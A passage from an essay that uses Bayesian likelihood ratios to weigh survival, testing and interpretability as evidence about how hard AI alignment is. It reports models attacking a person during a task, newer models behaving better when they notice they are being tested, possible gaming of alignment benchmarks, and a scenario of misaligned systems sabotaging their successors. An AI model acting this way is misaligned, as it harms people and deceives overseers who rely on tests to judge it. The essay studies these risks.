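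In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concludes that operational security failed and that the models showed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The institute's later experiments make it harder to argue that only security failed, and that models do nothing wrong by attacking what they believe is a simulation. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of this apparent progress may disappear when they think nobody is testing them.

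The incidents also bear on the critic's argument that developers can learn from repeated failure. Developers found these failures, published them and changed their practices. But one of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Seven months is a long time in AI development, and the critic's plan requires people to notice a failure before the faulty model has done much work on its successor.

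The following numbers are invented to compare this evidence with survival. If such incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now under hard alignment and a 60 per cent chance under easy alignment, the likelihood ratio of easy to hard is two thirds. Combined with a ratio of 1.01 for survival, that lowers a 20 per cent probability of easy alignment to about 14 per cent. Someone more impressed by the ordinary good conduct of released models might give that conduct a ratio of 1.5, which would bring the probability back to about 20 per cent. In either case, survival changes the result by less than one percentage point.

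### Ten years with dangerous systems

Survival will be stronger evidence about the difficulty of alignment once people live alongside systems that could kill everyone. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is then 1 per cent if alignment is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard. The chance of surviving ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, in the easy case and 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, in the hard case. Survival is about 2.6 times as likely in the easy case, so surviving the ten years would raise the probability that alignment is easy from 20 to 39 per cent.

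Each year of survival multiplies the odds that alignment is easy by only 1.1, so it would take 38 years to reach 90 per cent. If alignment is hard, humanity would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. The rival rules again give different results. If many planets share the same alignment difficulty, and as many people live after the ten years as before, SIA multiplies the odds by the full 2.6, SSA with everyone in the reference class by 1.8, and SSA with only survivors by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

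The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. If Hubinger is right about sabotage, misaligned systems might cooperate for a long time while they shape their successors. If there is an even chance that such systems would wait more than ten years before doing anything fatal, the chance of surviving the decade in the hard case rises from 35 to 67 per cent, and the ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.3. Surviving ten years would then be only slightly stronger evidence against the hard case than surviving one.

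If companies hold back their most dangerous systems for part of the decade, the risk in those years will be low whether alignment is easy or hard, so surviving them will mainly show that the companies were careful. Cotra notes that after the July incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

### Adding tests and interpretability

During those ten years, people would also test the systems and study how they work internally, which is called interpretability research. Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from survival, testing and interpretability by multiplying the likelihood ratios. The table uses the auditor's test from the beginning and adds an imaginary interpretability study in which researchers look for hidden goals and find none. The chance of this result is 80 per cent if alignment is easy and 16 per cent if it is hard.

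| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Probability that alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| Ten years of survival | 2.6 | 39% |
| A passed test | 3 | 66% |
| No hidden goals found | 5 | 91% |

One afternoon's test can therefore be stronger evidence than ten years of survival. But multiplying in this way is correct only if the results are independent of each other, both if alignment is easy and if it is hard. Often they won't be. A model that recognises tests may pass all of them for the same reason, in which case a hundred passes are little more evidence than one. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that models may notice evaluations more often than it believes, and Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies publish. Interpretability could help, because studying a model's internal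 workings might reveal that it was behaving well only for the test.

Survival depends partly on the tests if developers refuse to release any system that fails them. When a system passes, the remaining danger comes from problems the tests could have missed. Suppose that good tests and a clean interpretability study would leave an annual risk of 1 per cent if alignment is easy and 1.5 per cent if it is hard. Ten more years of survival would then favour easy alignment by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. If researchers could establish beyond doubt whether each system was misaligned, and the danger depended on nothing else, the two risks would be equal and the ratio would be 1.

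No existing method comes close to that. Even if one did, it would cover only the systems people had examined. Survival would still be some evidence about the others, such as a model whose developer skipped the tests to get ahead of a competitor.
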